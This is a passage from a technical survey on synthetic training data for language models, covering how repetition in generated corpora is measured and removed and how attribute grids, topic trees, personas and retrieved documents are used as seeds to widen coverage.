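The gain partly carried over to models trained on the conversations. A classifier that predicts whether the student's confusion was resolved had an F1 score of 0.65 when trained on the flow network's conversations, compared with 0.50 when trained on GPT-5.6-terra's own and 0.79 when trained on real ones. For predicting whether the student had a breakthrough, the flow network's conversations were hardly better than GPT-5.6-terra's own (0.72 against 0.71). For predicting whether the conversation went off topic, classifiers trained on generated data did at most slightly better than always guessing the same answer.

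The method needs a lot of preparation. Experts had to define the moves and the features used in the reward, and the planner learned from 2,500 real conversations with every turn labeled by move. The method also diversifies only the plan, and a language model still writes the sentences. On surface features such as message length, the flow network's conversations were about as easy to tell from real ones as those of the other methods.

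## How much generated text is repeated, and how repetition is measured

Developers usually report a data set's size in examples or tokens, but repetition can make either number misleading. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) gives the most detailed count for generated text. It analysed 2.51 billion tokens that a pipeline had produced from 167,034 published reports on individual patients, and found that only 10.9% of the tokens were unique content.

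### Copies from the pipeline and repeats from the model

The pipeline had Llama 3.3 70B extract information from each narrative in ten forms, or channels. One channel lists the diseases and other medical terms in the narrative, another contains questions about the patient, answered with reasoning, and another summarises the case. Lazem and Teahan sorted every text field in the output by its origin. For generated text, they counted the first occurrence of a string in the corpus as unique and every later identical one as a duplicate.

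| Origin of the text | Tokens (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patient narratives, each counted once | 104.2 | 4.2% |
| Generated text, first occurrence | 168.5 | 6.7% |
| Generated text, later identical occurrences | 298.3 | 11.9% |
| Copies of narrative text | 1,695.2 | 67.5% |
| Identifiers and other metadata | 244.6 | 9.7% |

The pipeline's software caused the copying by attaching the source passage to each extracted item, so that the item could be checked against the evidence. The model never had to write these passages. In one record, the extracted fact is "COVID-19", which takes up 0.3% of the text, while two copies of the narrative take up 72%. Across the corpus, the copies total about 16 times the length of the narratives. Storing each narrative once and pointing to it would shrink the text from about 10 GB to 2.5 GB without losing information.

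The repeated generations, by contrast, come from the model. Of the 466.8 million tokens of free text it wrote, 64% duplicated strings already in the corpus. The phrase "is significant as it" introduces the reasoning in 64,903 items. Post-training makes such repetition likely (see the previous section), but the pipeline also required rigid answer formats. Lazem and Teahan did not test how much each contributed.

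Some of that 64% is unavoidable. If 500 patients have hypertension, the channel that lists diseases has to contain "hypertension" 500 times, and 499 of those count as duplicates. Text also counts as a duplicate if it repeats text from another channel. Three of the ten channels, including the one that describes relations between medical terms, contain almost no generated text that is new to the corpus, probably because they restate what other channels have already extracted. These three contain about 30% of all the duplicate tokens.

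Repetition varies greatly between channels. Duplicates make up 71% of the tokens in the recommendations channel, 51% in risk questions, 20% in medical terms, and 0.0005% in summaries, where each patient has one summary with no source text attached. The same model wrote all the channels from the same narratives, so a developer can avoid much of the repetition by asking for a different kind of output.

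The summaries are probably less varied than that figure suggests. They average about 290 tokens, and two texts of that length will almost never be identical, even if they describe similar patients in similar phrases. A compression program, which saves space by exploiting repeated and predictable text, shrank the summaries by 81%. It shrank the lists of medical terms by only 76%, although a fifth of those lists are duplicates.

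### What removing the repeats did for a trained model

To test whether the redundancy affects training, Lazem and Teahan further trained a small clinical language model on three versions of the corpus, each cut to 174.3 million words. They then froze the model and trained a simple classifier on top of it to find disease names in research abstracts. The table shows F1 scores (from 0 to 1) on two human-labelled benchmarks, averaged over three training runs.

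| Training text | NCBI-Disease | BC5CDR-Disease |
|---|---|---|
| Raw corpus | 0.672 | 0.603 |
| Without the copied narratives | 0.688 | 0.616 |
| Without the copied narratives and the duplicates | 0.701 | 0.617 |

Models trained on the fully deduplicated corpus did better on both benchmarks than models trained on the raw corpus after 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 training steps (the table gives the results at 40,000). This is probably because the repeats displaced other text. The raw corpus is about 8.5 times as long as the deduplicated one, so cutting both to the same length presumably left most patients out of the raw version.

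The result reflects the pipeline's copies more than the model's repetition. Once the copies were gone, removing the remaining duplicates added 0.013 on one benchmark and 0.001 on the other. Both gains are smaller than the standard deviation between training runs (0.019).

The researchers had expected rare diseases to benefit most, because long, complicated cases produce more extracted items and therefore more copies, which leaves short reports on unusual diseases underrepresented in the raw corpus. But the gain on rare diseases was small and unstable. At the three training lengths, it was 0.035, 0.001 and 0.012 on NCBI-Disease, and 0.016, 0.020 and −0.012 on BC5CDR-Disease. The benchmarks contain only 152 and 353 mentions of rare diseases, respectively, so the test could have missed a modest benefit, but it provides no good evidence of one.

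Outside medicine, *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) also found that the share of near-duplicates was among the strongest predictors of worse results in more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs.

### From exact copies to paraphrases

Lazem and Teahan counted only identical strings. Other methods also find texts that are merely similar, and they differ in what they treat as similar. Consider four invented reviews:

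1. The sound is clear and the battery lasts all day.
2. The sound is clear and the battery lasts all day long.
3. The sound is awful but the battery lasts all day.
4. Audio comes through crisply, and one charge gets me to bedtime.

The second review is a near-duplicate of the first. The third uses mostly the same words but gives a different opinion, and the fourth gives the same opinion in different words. A developer who wants to remove repeated content should therefore delete reviews 2 and 4 and keep review 3. Here is how they compare with review 1 (the text below explains the measures):

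| Review | Same hash as review 1? | Jaccard similarity, three-word sequences | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 3 | No | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 4 | No | 0 | 0.10 |

**Exact hashing.** A hash function turns each text into a short fingerprint, and a program deletes any text whose fingerprint has already occurred. This is fast because the program handles each text only once, and it practically never deletes a text that isn't a copy. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing post-training data, uses it as the first of three filters. But a single extra word changes the fingerprint, so exact hashing keeps all four reviews.

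**MinHash.** To find near-duplicates, a program can break each text into overlapping sequences of words or characters, called shingles, and compare the two sets of shingles. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of shingles in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Review 1 has eight three-word shingles, starting with "the sound is" and "sound is clear". Review 2 has the same eight plus "all day long", so the two reviews share eight of nine distinct shingles, or 0.89. Review 3 shares only four of the twelve shingles that occur in either text.

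Comparing every pair of texts this way would take far too long for a large data set. MinHash replaces each set of shingles with a short signature. The program applies a hash function to all the shingles of a text and keeps the smallest value. Each distinct shingle in two texts combined is equally likely to have the smallest value, and the texts get the same minimum only if that shingle occurs in both. The probability of a match is therefore exactly $J$. Repeating this with, say, 100 hash functions gives each text a signature of 100 minimums, and the share that match is a good estimate of the Jaccard similarity.

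The program still needs to avoid comparing all the signatures with each other. It divides each signature into bands and compares two texts only if they agree on an entire band. With $b$ bands of $r$ values, the probability of a comparison is

$$1-(1-J^r)^b$$

With 20 bands of five values, reviews 1 and 2 would almost certainly be compared, while reviews 1 and 3 would have about an 8% chance.

MinHash works well for detecting templated text. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) used it on web text because many pages are identical except for a few filled-in fields. The results depend heavily on the settings. *CuratorKIT* uses sequences of three characters and a threshold of 0.85. With three-character sequences, review 2 scores 0.91 against review 1, and review 3 scores 0.62, almost twice its score with three-word sequences.

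MinHash finds many more duplicates than exact hashing in some datasets and only slightly more in others. In a sample of 76,400 generated strings, Lazem and Teahan found that 57.8% were unique by exact matching and 56.3% by MinHash, so most of the repetition was word for word. The sample probably understates the difference, because it was only 2% of the generated text and a string's near-duplicates may be in the rest. The difference was much larger for prompts people had typed into a chatbot. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that exact matching found 5.81% duplicates among 13,197 such prompts, and MinHash found 31.32%.

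At the other extreme, *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) reports that MinHash flagged only 1,729 of its 159.6 million generated documents on scientific and technical subjects as near-duplicates. This shows that the generator rarely produced the same document twice, which is a much weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the content is highly diverse. The test used shingles of length 60. If these are sequences of 60 words, two documents could differ by only one word in every 60 and still have no shingle in common.

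**ROUGE-L.** This measure uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $\ell$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$, the usual score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

Reviews 1 and 3 share eight words, "the sound is … the battery lasts all day". Each review has ten words, so the score is 16/20, or 0.80.

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) made ROUGE-L a standard filter with *Self-Instruct*. They started with 175 tasks written by people and had GPT-3 generate new ones, showing it eight existing tasks in each prompt. They kept a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L score with every instruction already in the collection was below 0.7. The final collection had 52,445 instructions. Later projects copied the threshold, including *SeRL* (2025), which generates instructions for reinforcement learning.

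With this threshold, the filter would delete review 2, but it would also delete review 3, the only one with a new opinion. It would keep the paraphrase. The filter is also slow because it compares each new text with all the earlier ones. For 52,445 instructions, it makes about 1.4 billion comparisons, not counting those for rejected instructions.

**Embedding similarity.** An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and a program deletes texts whose vectors have a cosine similarity to another text's vector above some threshold. Of the four methods, only this one could identify review 4 as a repeat, depending on the model and the threshold, because it doesn't rely on shared words. It might also delete review 3, which has the same subject and most of the same words as review 1.

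*Fine-T2I* (2026) used embeddings to find duplicates in a collection of generated prompts for image models. Its developers feared that MinHash would delete the many prompts that followed the same sentence pattern but differed in important details. They removed any prompt whose embedding similarity to another was above 0.8. This may also delete original material, because texts with different ideas can be that similar, as some of the metaphors in the previous section were.

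A safer approach is to use embeddings only to find candidate duplicates. *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) flagged pairs of programming problems with a similarity above 0.90, then had a language model judge whether the two were functionally identical. This check helps because two sorting problems can read almost the same but need different solutions because of one constraint. It requires a model call for each flagged pair, which is practical when there are few of them.

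### Scores for a whole data set

Deduplication involves deciding whether to keep each text. To compare two generators or two prompts, a developer needs one number for each whole set of texts, and several such measures are in common use.

The simplest is the share of **distinct n-grams**, where an n-gram is a sequence of $n$ words:

$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different }n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of }n\text{-grams}}$$

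The four reviews contain 42 words, 22 of them distinct, so distinct-1 is 0.52. They contain 34 three-word sequences, 22 of them distinct, so distinct-3 is 0.65. Higher values mean more variety.

**Self-BLEU** adapts a score from machine translation. BLEU measures how many of a text's short word sequences, usually of one to four words, also occur in a reference text. To get Self-BLEU for a set $S$, a program scores each text with all the others as references and takes the average:

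$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\text{BLEU}(s,\,S\setminus\{s\})$$

Lower Self-BLEU scores mean more variety. The computation required grows with the square of the number of texts, according to *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021). *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) estimated that Self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours to compute for about 50,000 instructions.

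The **compression ratio** takes much less computation. A program joins all the texts, compresses the result with a tool such as gzip, and divides the original size by the compressed size. Repetitive text compresses well, so a higher ratio means less variety. (Lazem and Teahan report the inverse.) Their full corpus has a gzip ratio of about 17, and the part without copies and duplicates has a ratio of 4.4. Gzip only looks for repeats within the preceding 32 kilobytes, so it would find a headphone review that recurs forty calls later but not a thousand calls later. The order of the texts can therefore affect the ratio.

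The same measure separates model-written from human-written instructions in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*. Early OpenAI models wrote two of the five collections it compares, Alpaca and Unnatural Instructions. These had ratios of 3.1 and 4.2, while the three human-written collections had ratios between 2.6 and 2.9. When the researchers cut the texts to equal length, the gap widened, with ratios of 3.3 and 6.0 for the model-written collections and 2.4 to 2.8 for the human-written ones.

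Longer texts reuse more words and phrases, so they look less varied. In the same study, news articles averaging 452 words had a higher compression ratio than their 52-word summaries, though journalists wrote both. Length also affects distinct n-gram scores, while Self-BLEU is less sensitive to it. A developer comparing two generators should at least use texts of about the same length.

None of these three measures would notice that review 4 repeats review 1. **Mean embedding similarity** can pick up such paraphrases. It is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of texts:

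$$\bar{s}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of text $i$. Some papers report the mean distance, $1-\bar{s}$, instead. The measure is easy to understand, but it changes less and less as a set becomes more varied. Suppose a large set is divided into groups of equal size, and two texts have a similarity of 1 if they are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The mean similarity is then about one over the number of groups. Going from two groups to four lowers it from 0.50 to 0.25, but going from 50 to 100 lowers it only from 0.02 to 0.01.

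The **Vendi score** avoids this problem. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took the idea from ecology, where researchers count the effective number of species in a population. The score starts from a table $K$ of the similarities between all $n$ texts, with each text having a similarity of 1 to itself. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

$$\text{VS}=\exp\left(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right)$$

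The eigenvalues add up to 1, and each can be read as the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of variation. The score ranges from 1, when all texts are the same, to $n$, when they have nothing in common.

Take three reviews, of which the first two have a similarity of 0.9 and the third has a similarity of 0 to both:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9&0\\0.9&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

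The eigenvalues of $K/3$ are $1.9/3\approx0.633$, $1/3\approx0.333$ and $0.1/3\approx0.033$. The sum in the exponent is $0.289+0.366+0.113=0.769$, and $e^{0.769}$ is about 2.16, so the set is slightly more diverse than a set of two completely different reviews. If two of the three reviews were identical, the score would fall to 1.89. It would be below 2 because one kind of review would be twice as common as the other. A set with 90 identical reviews about sound and ten identical reviews about battery life has a score of only 1.38.

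The Vendi score depends on proportions, so copying an entire data set ten times leaves it unchanged. With cosine similarity, the score also cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding vectors. A common small embedding model has 384 dimensions, so even a million texts score at most 384. The score is useful for comparing sets of similar size with the same embedding model, but it doesn't give the number of different texts in a large corpus.

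Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, applied both embedding measures to sets of 1,000 lines of text. A set with only news had a Vendi score of 90, while a set that also included research abstracts, software discussions and video transcripts scored 203. The mean distance rose from 0.81 to 0.95, a change that is much harder to interpret.

They also compared the variety of about 800 essays by people with that of about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model for meaning, the human essays scored 89 and the generated ones 84. With an embedding model for writing style, they scored 3.3 and 1.6. A developer who measured only meaning would have concluded that the generated essays were nearly as varied as the human ones.

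*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 embedding measures rise as a data set becomes more varied. The study used sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, and how different the topics were from one another. For each of these properties, it checked whether a measure put five sets in the right order. The Vendi score had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the correct order. The best result was 0.88, for Graph Entropy, which is based on the distances from each text to all the others.

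Mean distance did worse than both, and the paper advises against using it, even though it is the most common choice. (The comparison of prompting methods in the previous section relied on mean similarity.) Mean distance did considerably better, however, with one of the larger embedding models. No measure responded to only one of the three kinds of variety, so a developer can't tell from a higher score whether a data set has more topics or just a more even mix of the same ones.

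When the relevant categories are known, developers can get a result that is easier to interpret by labeling every example and computing the entropy of the labels, as *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) does for synthetic tests of AI agents. For headphone reviews, each label could be the feature that the review discusses. The labels directly show which features are rare, but only for categories that the developer thought of in advance.

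### What deduplication cannot do

Deduplication happens after generation, so it doesn't recover the computation used to write the duplicates. The clinical corpus took about 1,200 hours on high-end graphics processors. Removing the pipeline's copies reduces storage and later processing, but some of those hours went into duplicates the model wrote. Strict filters also waste computation, because they reject text that has already been generated. *SeDi-Instruct* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) reports that the 0.7 threshold from *Self-Instruct* requires generating about 24,000 instructions to get 10,000 that pass. The rejection rate also rises as the collection grows, because each new instruction is compared with more existing ones.

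Kim and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.85, which rejects only about 20% of instructions. To limit the harm from the extra near-duplicates, they grouped similar instructions and built each training batch from different groups. Their complete method cost 36% less than the original and produced a model that was 5.2% more accurate. The method also replaced the example instructions in the prompts with better ones during training, so the looser filter may have contributed little to the higher accuracy.

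Deduplication can also delete repeats that belong in the data, because a model may need to learn how common something is. If 500 patients have one disease and one patient has another, each disease appears once in a list of diagnoses after exact deduplication. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) says that near-duplicates can be worth keeping when they cover an especially valuable part of the data, though for general pre-training it is usually better to remove them. One compromise would be to limit the number of copies instead of allowing only one.

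Deduplication can't add topics that the generator left out. The clinical corpus contained only 194 of the 403 different diseases in the NCBI-Disease test. The model trained on the deduplicated corpus had an F1 score of 0.47 on the missing diseases and 0.87 on common ones. Training on the raw corpus gave 0.44 on the missing diseases, so deduplication closed very little of the gap.

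## Narrow topics, and the seeds used to widen them

A data set with no duplicates can still cover very little of its subject. The instruction "Write a short positive review of a pair of headphones" leaves open who bought them, how long ago, and what the buyer liked. The generator has to fill in these details, and it tends to do so in much the same way in every call. The usual remedy is to include in the prompt a seed that specifies some of them.

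### What a plain prompt leaves to the generator

Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) provided the first systematic evidence in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*. They used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to write training data for topic classifiers. In their plain prompt, they asked for a New York Times article on a topic such as the federal budget. In a second kind of prompt, called AttrPrompt, they also specified a subtopic, length, writing style and continent.

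The paper prints three budget articles generated from the plain prompt, and all three open in Washington. Those generated from prompts with attributes are about Germany, Mexico and Japan. Across the whole set, a classifier that the researchers trained to recognise an article's continent placed 68% of the plain-prompt articles in North America and 0.7% in Africa. These figures are approximate, because the classifier agreed with human annotators on only 82% of a sample.

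Real New York Times articles also lean heavily towards North America, so the skew in ChatGPT's articles may come from imitating the newspaper. But the two skews didn't always match. Many more of the real tennis articles were about North America than about Oceania, while the reverse was true of the generated ones. A developer therefore can't assume that generated data has the same skew as the real data.

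The next table compares the two kinds of prompt on four data sets. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between texts with the same label, so a lower value means the texts are more varied. Accuracy is the percentage of human-written test texts that a small classifier labels correctly.

| Data set | Similarity: plain | With attributes | Real texts | Accuracy: plain | With attributes | Real texts |
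|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (26 topics) | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 75.5 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
| Amazon reviews (23) | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 57.3 | 66.1 | 82.2 |
| Reddit posts (45) | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 53.5 | 63.3 | 84.2 |
| StackExchange questions (50) | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 42.9 | 49.0 | 67.6 |

The attributes raised accuracy by about 6 to 10 points. They made each example slightly more expensive, but 5% of the budget was enough to match the classifiers trained on the full plain-prompt sets. Raising the temperature had almost no effect. On news, going from 1 to 2 raised the plain prompt's accuracy from 76.0% to 76.6%.

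The variety of attribute values itself seems to matter, not just a few particularly good values. When Yu and colleagues fixed one attribute at a time and left the others random, accuracy usually fell. They then combined the best value of each attribute in a single prompt, and the result was clearly worse than with random values.

Attributes did much less to vary the wording. The generated news articles contained 20,600 different words with the plain prompt and 21,400 with attributes, compared with 70,800 in the same number of real articles. Articles on different topics also became somewhat more alike, probably because all the topics shared the same continents and styles.

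### A grid of attributes

To build their grid, Yu and colleagues asked ChatGPT which attributes matter for a news article and chose four of its suggestions. They then had it propose values, such as ten subtopics for each topic. With six continents, five writing styles and two lengths, this gave 600 combinations per topic. For each article, a program drew one combination at random and put it into the prompt.

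They needed only about 350 articles per topic, so random draws would have left more than half of the combinations unused. This is not a serious problem, because each continent still came up nearly 60 times.

Here is an invented grid for positive headphone reviews:

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Feature praised | sound, comfort, battery life, microphone, Bluetooth pairing, durability, price, quick refund | 8 |
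| Buyer | commuter, runner, gamer, student, office worker, parent buying for a child | 6 |
| Time since purchase | one day, one week, one month, one year, three years | 5 |
| Connection | wired, wireless | 2 |
| Length | short, long | 2 |

There are 8 × 6 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 960 combinations, but some make no sense. Ordinary wired headphones have neither a battery nor Bluetooth, which rules out 2 × 6 × 5 × 1 × 2 = 120 combinations. Nobody can praise durability after one day (24 combinations), and a shop is unlikely to give a quick refund after three years (another 24). Removing all of these leaves 792 combinations.

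Deleting the bad combinations slightly skews the mix of features. Battery life is left in 60 combinations and sound in 120, so if a program draws evenly from the remaining combinations, 7.6% of the reviews will be about battery life instead of 12.5%. The program can avoid this by drawing the feature first and then choosing the other values only from those compatible with it.

The skew is much larger if the generator picks the combinations itself. With even draws, a parent praises a quick refund on a wired pair in 1/8 × 1/6 × 1/2 of reviews, or about 104 in 10,000. If the model instead picks the refund 2% of the time, the parent 5% and the wired pair 20%, and these choices are independent, the share falls to 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.20, or two in 10,000. The skews multiply, so a grid with hundreds of possible combinations can still produce a narrow data set.

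Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Q: What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, describe the same trade-off for people who generate test queries. Listing every combination and filtering out the bad ones guarantees that rare cases are included. Combinations proposed by a model are more realistic but tend to be generic, so they recommend this method only when many combinations would be invalid. Either way, they suggest writing the first 20 combinations by hand. They also use a separate prompt to turn each combination into a query, which avoids repetitive phrasing.

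Filtering can also be necessary to keep the labels correct. For the topic "economy", ChatGPT suggested a subtopic about the effect of trade tariffs on manufacturers, which fits "international business" just as well, so an article about it could end up with a misleading label. Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT check each subtopic against the five most similar topics and deleted the ambiguous ones. On Amazon reviews, the check accounted for about half of the gain from attributes; without it, accuracy was 61.7%.

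Once every combination has been used, further calls have to reuse prompts. Generating 10,000 reviews from 792 combinations means using each prompt about 13 times, and those 13 reviews may be very similar. To avoid this, Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, have the model write several different prompts for a combination in one call, then use some of them. For still larger data sets, they show the model its earlier prompts and ask for a different one. Their system also sorts attributes into compatible groups before drawing from them, which avoids combinations such as a horror novel for toddlers.

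### Brainstorming topics before examples

A grid works when the developer knows which details should vary. For broader data, such as questions on any academic subject, the developer first needs a long list of topics, which a model can generate. The developer then uses a second prompt to generate an example for each topic. Wang, Yang and colleagues generated their search data this way.

The method gets its variety from a list of topics. A model varies its answers more when it writes them as a list, because the earlier ones are in its context. A list of 20 topics also takes much less text to generate than 20 finished examples, and it's short enough for a person to read through.

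*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition on story similarity, used seeds because its first generated stories were repetitive. The organisers had several commercial models suggest topics, such as a love triangle or a superhero's origin, and put one topic into each story prompt. *Privasis* (2026), which generates invented personal records, provides clearer evidence that seeds increase diversity. When its developers removed the seeds for record type and format, the records became much less varied in meaning, even though another part of the system was still selecting for diversity.

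Because very long lists don't work well, many developers build a tree by having the model divide a subject into fields, then each field into subfields. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), which generates textbooks, obtained 12,657 narrow subfields this way. It had to remove near-duplicates first, because a subfield that appears under two names makes the coverage look broader than it is. It then generated 10 to 15 search queries for each topic and used the retrieved documents as source material.

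Another problem with trees is that they work best when their categories don't overlap, as *CircuitSynth* (2026) points out in proposing an alternative. A topic like medical law belongs in two branches, so it will either appear twice or be missing from one of them.

### Personas

A persona is a short description of an invented person. The developer puts it into the prompt and asks for a question this person might ask, or an answer from their point of view. *FALCON* (2026) uses personas to generate questions about databases. For each table, a model invents someone who would use it, with goals and an example question. For data on a reality show, the model invented a TV producer looking for the best time slot. One prompt asks for common personas, such as a software engineer, and another for unusual ones, such as a designer of tabletop racing games.

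The best-known collection, PersonaHub (2024), contains a billion personas that a model derived from web text. Many are very specific, such as a public-relations manager who knows about press releases for influencers. The assumption is that more specific personas will produce more varied text.

Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) tested this assumption in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*. They took 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 PersonaHub personas, and made a short version of each persona from its first clause, such as "a PR manager". Two models answered the prompts with detailed personas, with short ones and with none. In some runs the prompt also limited the answer to about the length of a human one. The table gives the compression ratio of the models' answers, where lower means less repetition. The human answers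 had a ratio of 2.51.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Short persona | 2.71 | 2.30 |
| Detailed persona | 2.71 | 2.27 |
| No persona, length limit | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Short persona, length limit | 2.51 | 2.24 |
| Detailed persona, length limit | 2.51 | 2.20 |

Personas helped a little, and the extra detail added almost nothing. With Llama, the length limit had a larger effect than any persona, partly because shorter texts score as more varied on the measure used. An embedding-based measure, meant to capture similarity of meaning, barely changed with personas. Llama also repeated long phrases across its answers more often with personas. Smaller models benefited less than the two larger ones.

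The result may not apply to every use of personas, because every persona in this experiment answered the same prompts, whereas developers often use personas to decide what a prompt should be about. A detail such as press releases for influencers might have little effect on a poem about autumn but could lead to a new kind of question. Kambhatla and colleagues didn't compare questions generated from detailed and short personas, but they did compare two sets of persona-based instructions with two sets written by people. The persona-based sets were more repetitive (compression ratios of 2.84 and 3.20, against 2.47 and 2.58). The comparison didn't include instructions generated without personas, so it can't show how much the personas helped.

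The experiment also suggests that personas are least useful when the prompt is long. Answers from the detailed and short versions of a persona tended to be more alike for longer prompts (a rank correlation of 0.36), probably because a long instruction leaves fewer decisions for a persona to influence.

### Real documents as seeds

Instead of inventing seeds, a developer can take them from existing text, as is usual for search queries. Divekar and Durrett (2024), in *SYNTHESIZRR*, extended the idea to classification, where the training examples don't normally have source documents. Their procedure has four steps:

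1. The developer collects 50 to 100 human-written examples for each label.
2. A retriever uses each example as a query and finds up to 50 related documents in a large collection. It discards those with a cosine similarity below 0.4, which are probably irrelevant, and those above 0.9, which may be copies of the example.
3. The generator receives one document and one label and rewrites the document as a text with that label.
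4. The developer trains a classifier on the results.

For electronics reviews, the collection contained product descriptions. Given the description of a right-angled laptop microphone, the generator wrote a review that praised it for online meetings but mentioned distortion when the speaker moved around. Without a document, it wrote about an unnamed external drive with unclear instructions.

The 8,000 real reviews mentioned 3,943 different organisations, compared with 2,718 in the set generated from documents and 480 in the set generated from examples alone. When asked for a brand, a model keeps repeating famous ones and misses the many obscure ones found in a product catalogue.

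The effect on accuracy was smaller. Across six tasks, classifiers trained on the document-based data averaged 81.4%, against 80.1% for data generated from examples alone. Training directly on the human-written examples from step 1 gave 80.3%, so generating thousands of extra texts added only about one point. The advantage was much larger when the generator was given no examples (77.3% against 65.3%), but the document-based method still used the human examples to find its documents, while the other method didn't use them at all.

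Divekar and Durrett also compared their data with an AttrPrompt data set for sorting news into four topics. Their method gave higher accuracy (84.6%, against 79.8% for AttrPrompt) and less repetition. The two data sets came from different generators, so it is hard to attribute these improvements to the documents alone.

The main requirement is a large collection of documents close to the task, which many languages and specialised fields don't have. The documents also make every prompt longer and more expensive, and errors in them can end up in the training data. The training data will also have the same skew as the collection. For example, news from Europe and the United States will supply plenty of real names, but few from Africa.

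### Varying the wording and the values

Seeds usually determine what a text is about, but in some data small details matter just as much. An assistant that can call software functions has to turn "How much is Apple stock worth?" into a call such as `stock_query(ticker="AAPL")`. Developers of training data for such assistants have concentrated on covering many functions. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) argue that they have neglected variety in the wording of requests and in the calls' arguments, the values passed to the functions. In ToolACE, an earlier generated data set, most of the currency arguments are US dollars. A model trained on such data may handle Apple's ticker correctly but fail on a small company's.

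Their method uses a diversity score to choose seeds. It first picks a function and generates several candidate values for an argument, with the earlier values in the prompt. Each candidate $c$ then receives a score for how much it would add to the diversity $D$ of the existing collection $E$:

$$\text{score}(c)=D(E\cup\{c\})-D(E)$$

If the collection contains nine US dollars and one yen, the entropy of the currencies, $D$, is 0.33. Adding another dollar would lower it by 0.02, while adding a Brazilian real would raise it by 0.28, so the program keeps the real. Similar arguments share one collection, so a city already used for a weather forecast also counts as used when the program chooses a city for a hotel booking.

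The generator then writes a request that matches the finished call. It goes through several rounds. After each one, a model revises the instructions based on which candidates scored well and which a filter rejected as unrealistic. The scores for requests cover vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning. Nobody has to list personas or styles in advance, so the same procedure works for new functions.

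Greenstein and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,793 examples they had generated, and trained the same model on equally large samples of ToolACE and of APIGen, another generated data set. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark, the model trained on their examples scored 85.2%, compared with 77.8% for ToolACE and 77.1% for APIGen. It was somewhat worse at recognising requests that no function could fulfil (92.9%, against 95.4% and 97.5%). Diversity may not explain the whole gain, because the three pipelines differ in other respects. For example, Greenstein and colleagues deliberately included similar but wrong functions among the choices.

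When a request needed several calls, varying the arguments of every call at once raised the diversity scores but produced too many implausible combinations, as with the headphone grid. The method therefore varies the arguments of one call and has a model fill in the others to match. Scoring gets slower as the collection grows, and the paper doesn't test the method on the tens of thousands of examples that the older data sets contain.

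### When a model writes the seeds

Most of these methods use a language model to write the seeds, whether subtopics, tasks or personas. A model that writes too many headphone reviews about sound may also put sound at the top of its list of subtopics and leave out refunds. Seeds from that list then spread the examples evenly over too narrow a range of subtopics.

Davidson and colleagues measured how much a model leaves out by having Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash build topic trees for six subjects and comparing them with trees by human experts. When the model expanded each branch in a single attempt, its trees covered only about half of the experts' entries. When it made several proposals for each branch and then reviewed them in a separate call, coverage rose to between 74% and 78%. The model also added many relevant topics that the experts had not listed. Stronger models may miss less, but when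 any model omits a topic near the top of a tree, it also omits everything below that topic.

The same paper reports that its generated data nearly always covered more of the topic trees than real data did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model built the trees. A topic that the model left out would be missing from both the generated data and the trees used to measure coverage.

The skew in personas depends on the model. *The Personality Trap* (2026) had several models generate personas to match the answers to a personality test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 generated more women and two Llama models generated more men, while 29% of GPT-4o's personas were non-binary. Asking for diversity isn't enough to correct such skews. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) reports that a request for diverse personas typically produces groups of stereotypes, with few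 extreme or unusual combinations of traits.

Replacing values afterwards is not enough either. Greenstein and colleagues had a model propose four alternative arguments for every example in the older data sets, then picked one at random. The arguments became slightly more diverse in ToolACE but less diverse in APIGen, presumably because the model replaced unusual values with common ones.

People can correct the seeds before generation starts. In *NodeSyn* (2026), experts refined a model's topic tree, and three reviewers then judged each entry. Such a review is feasible because a tree has far fewer entries than the finished data set has examples. It depends on the reviewers noticing missing topics, which is harder than spotting ones that don't belong.

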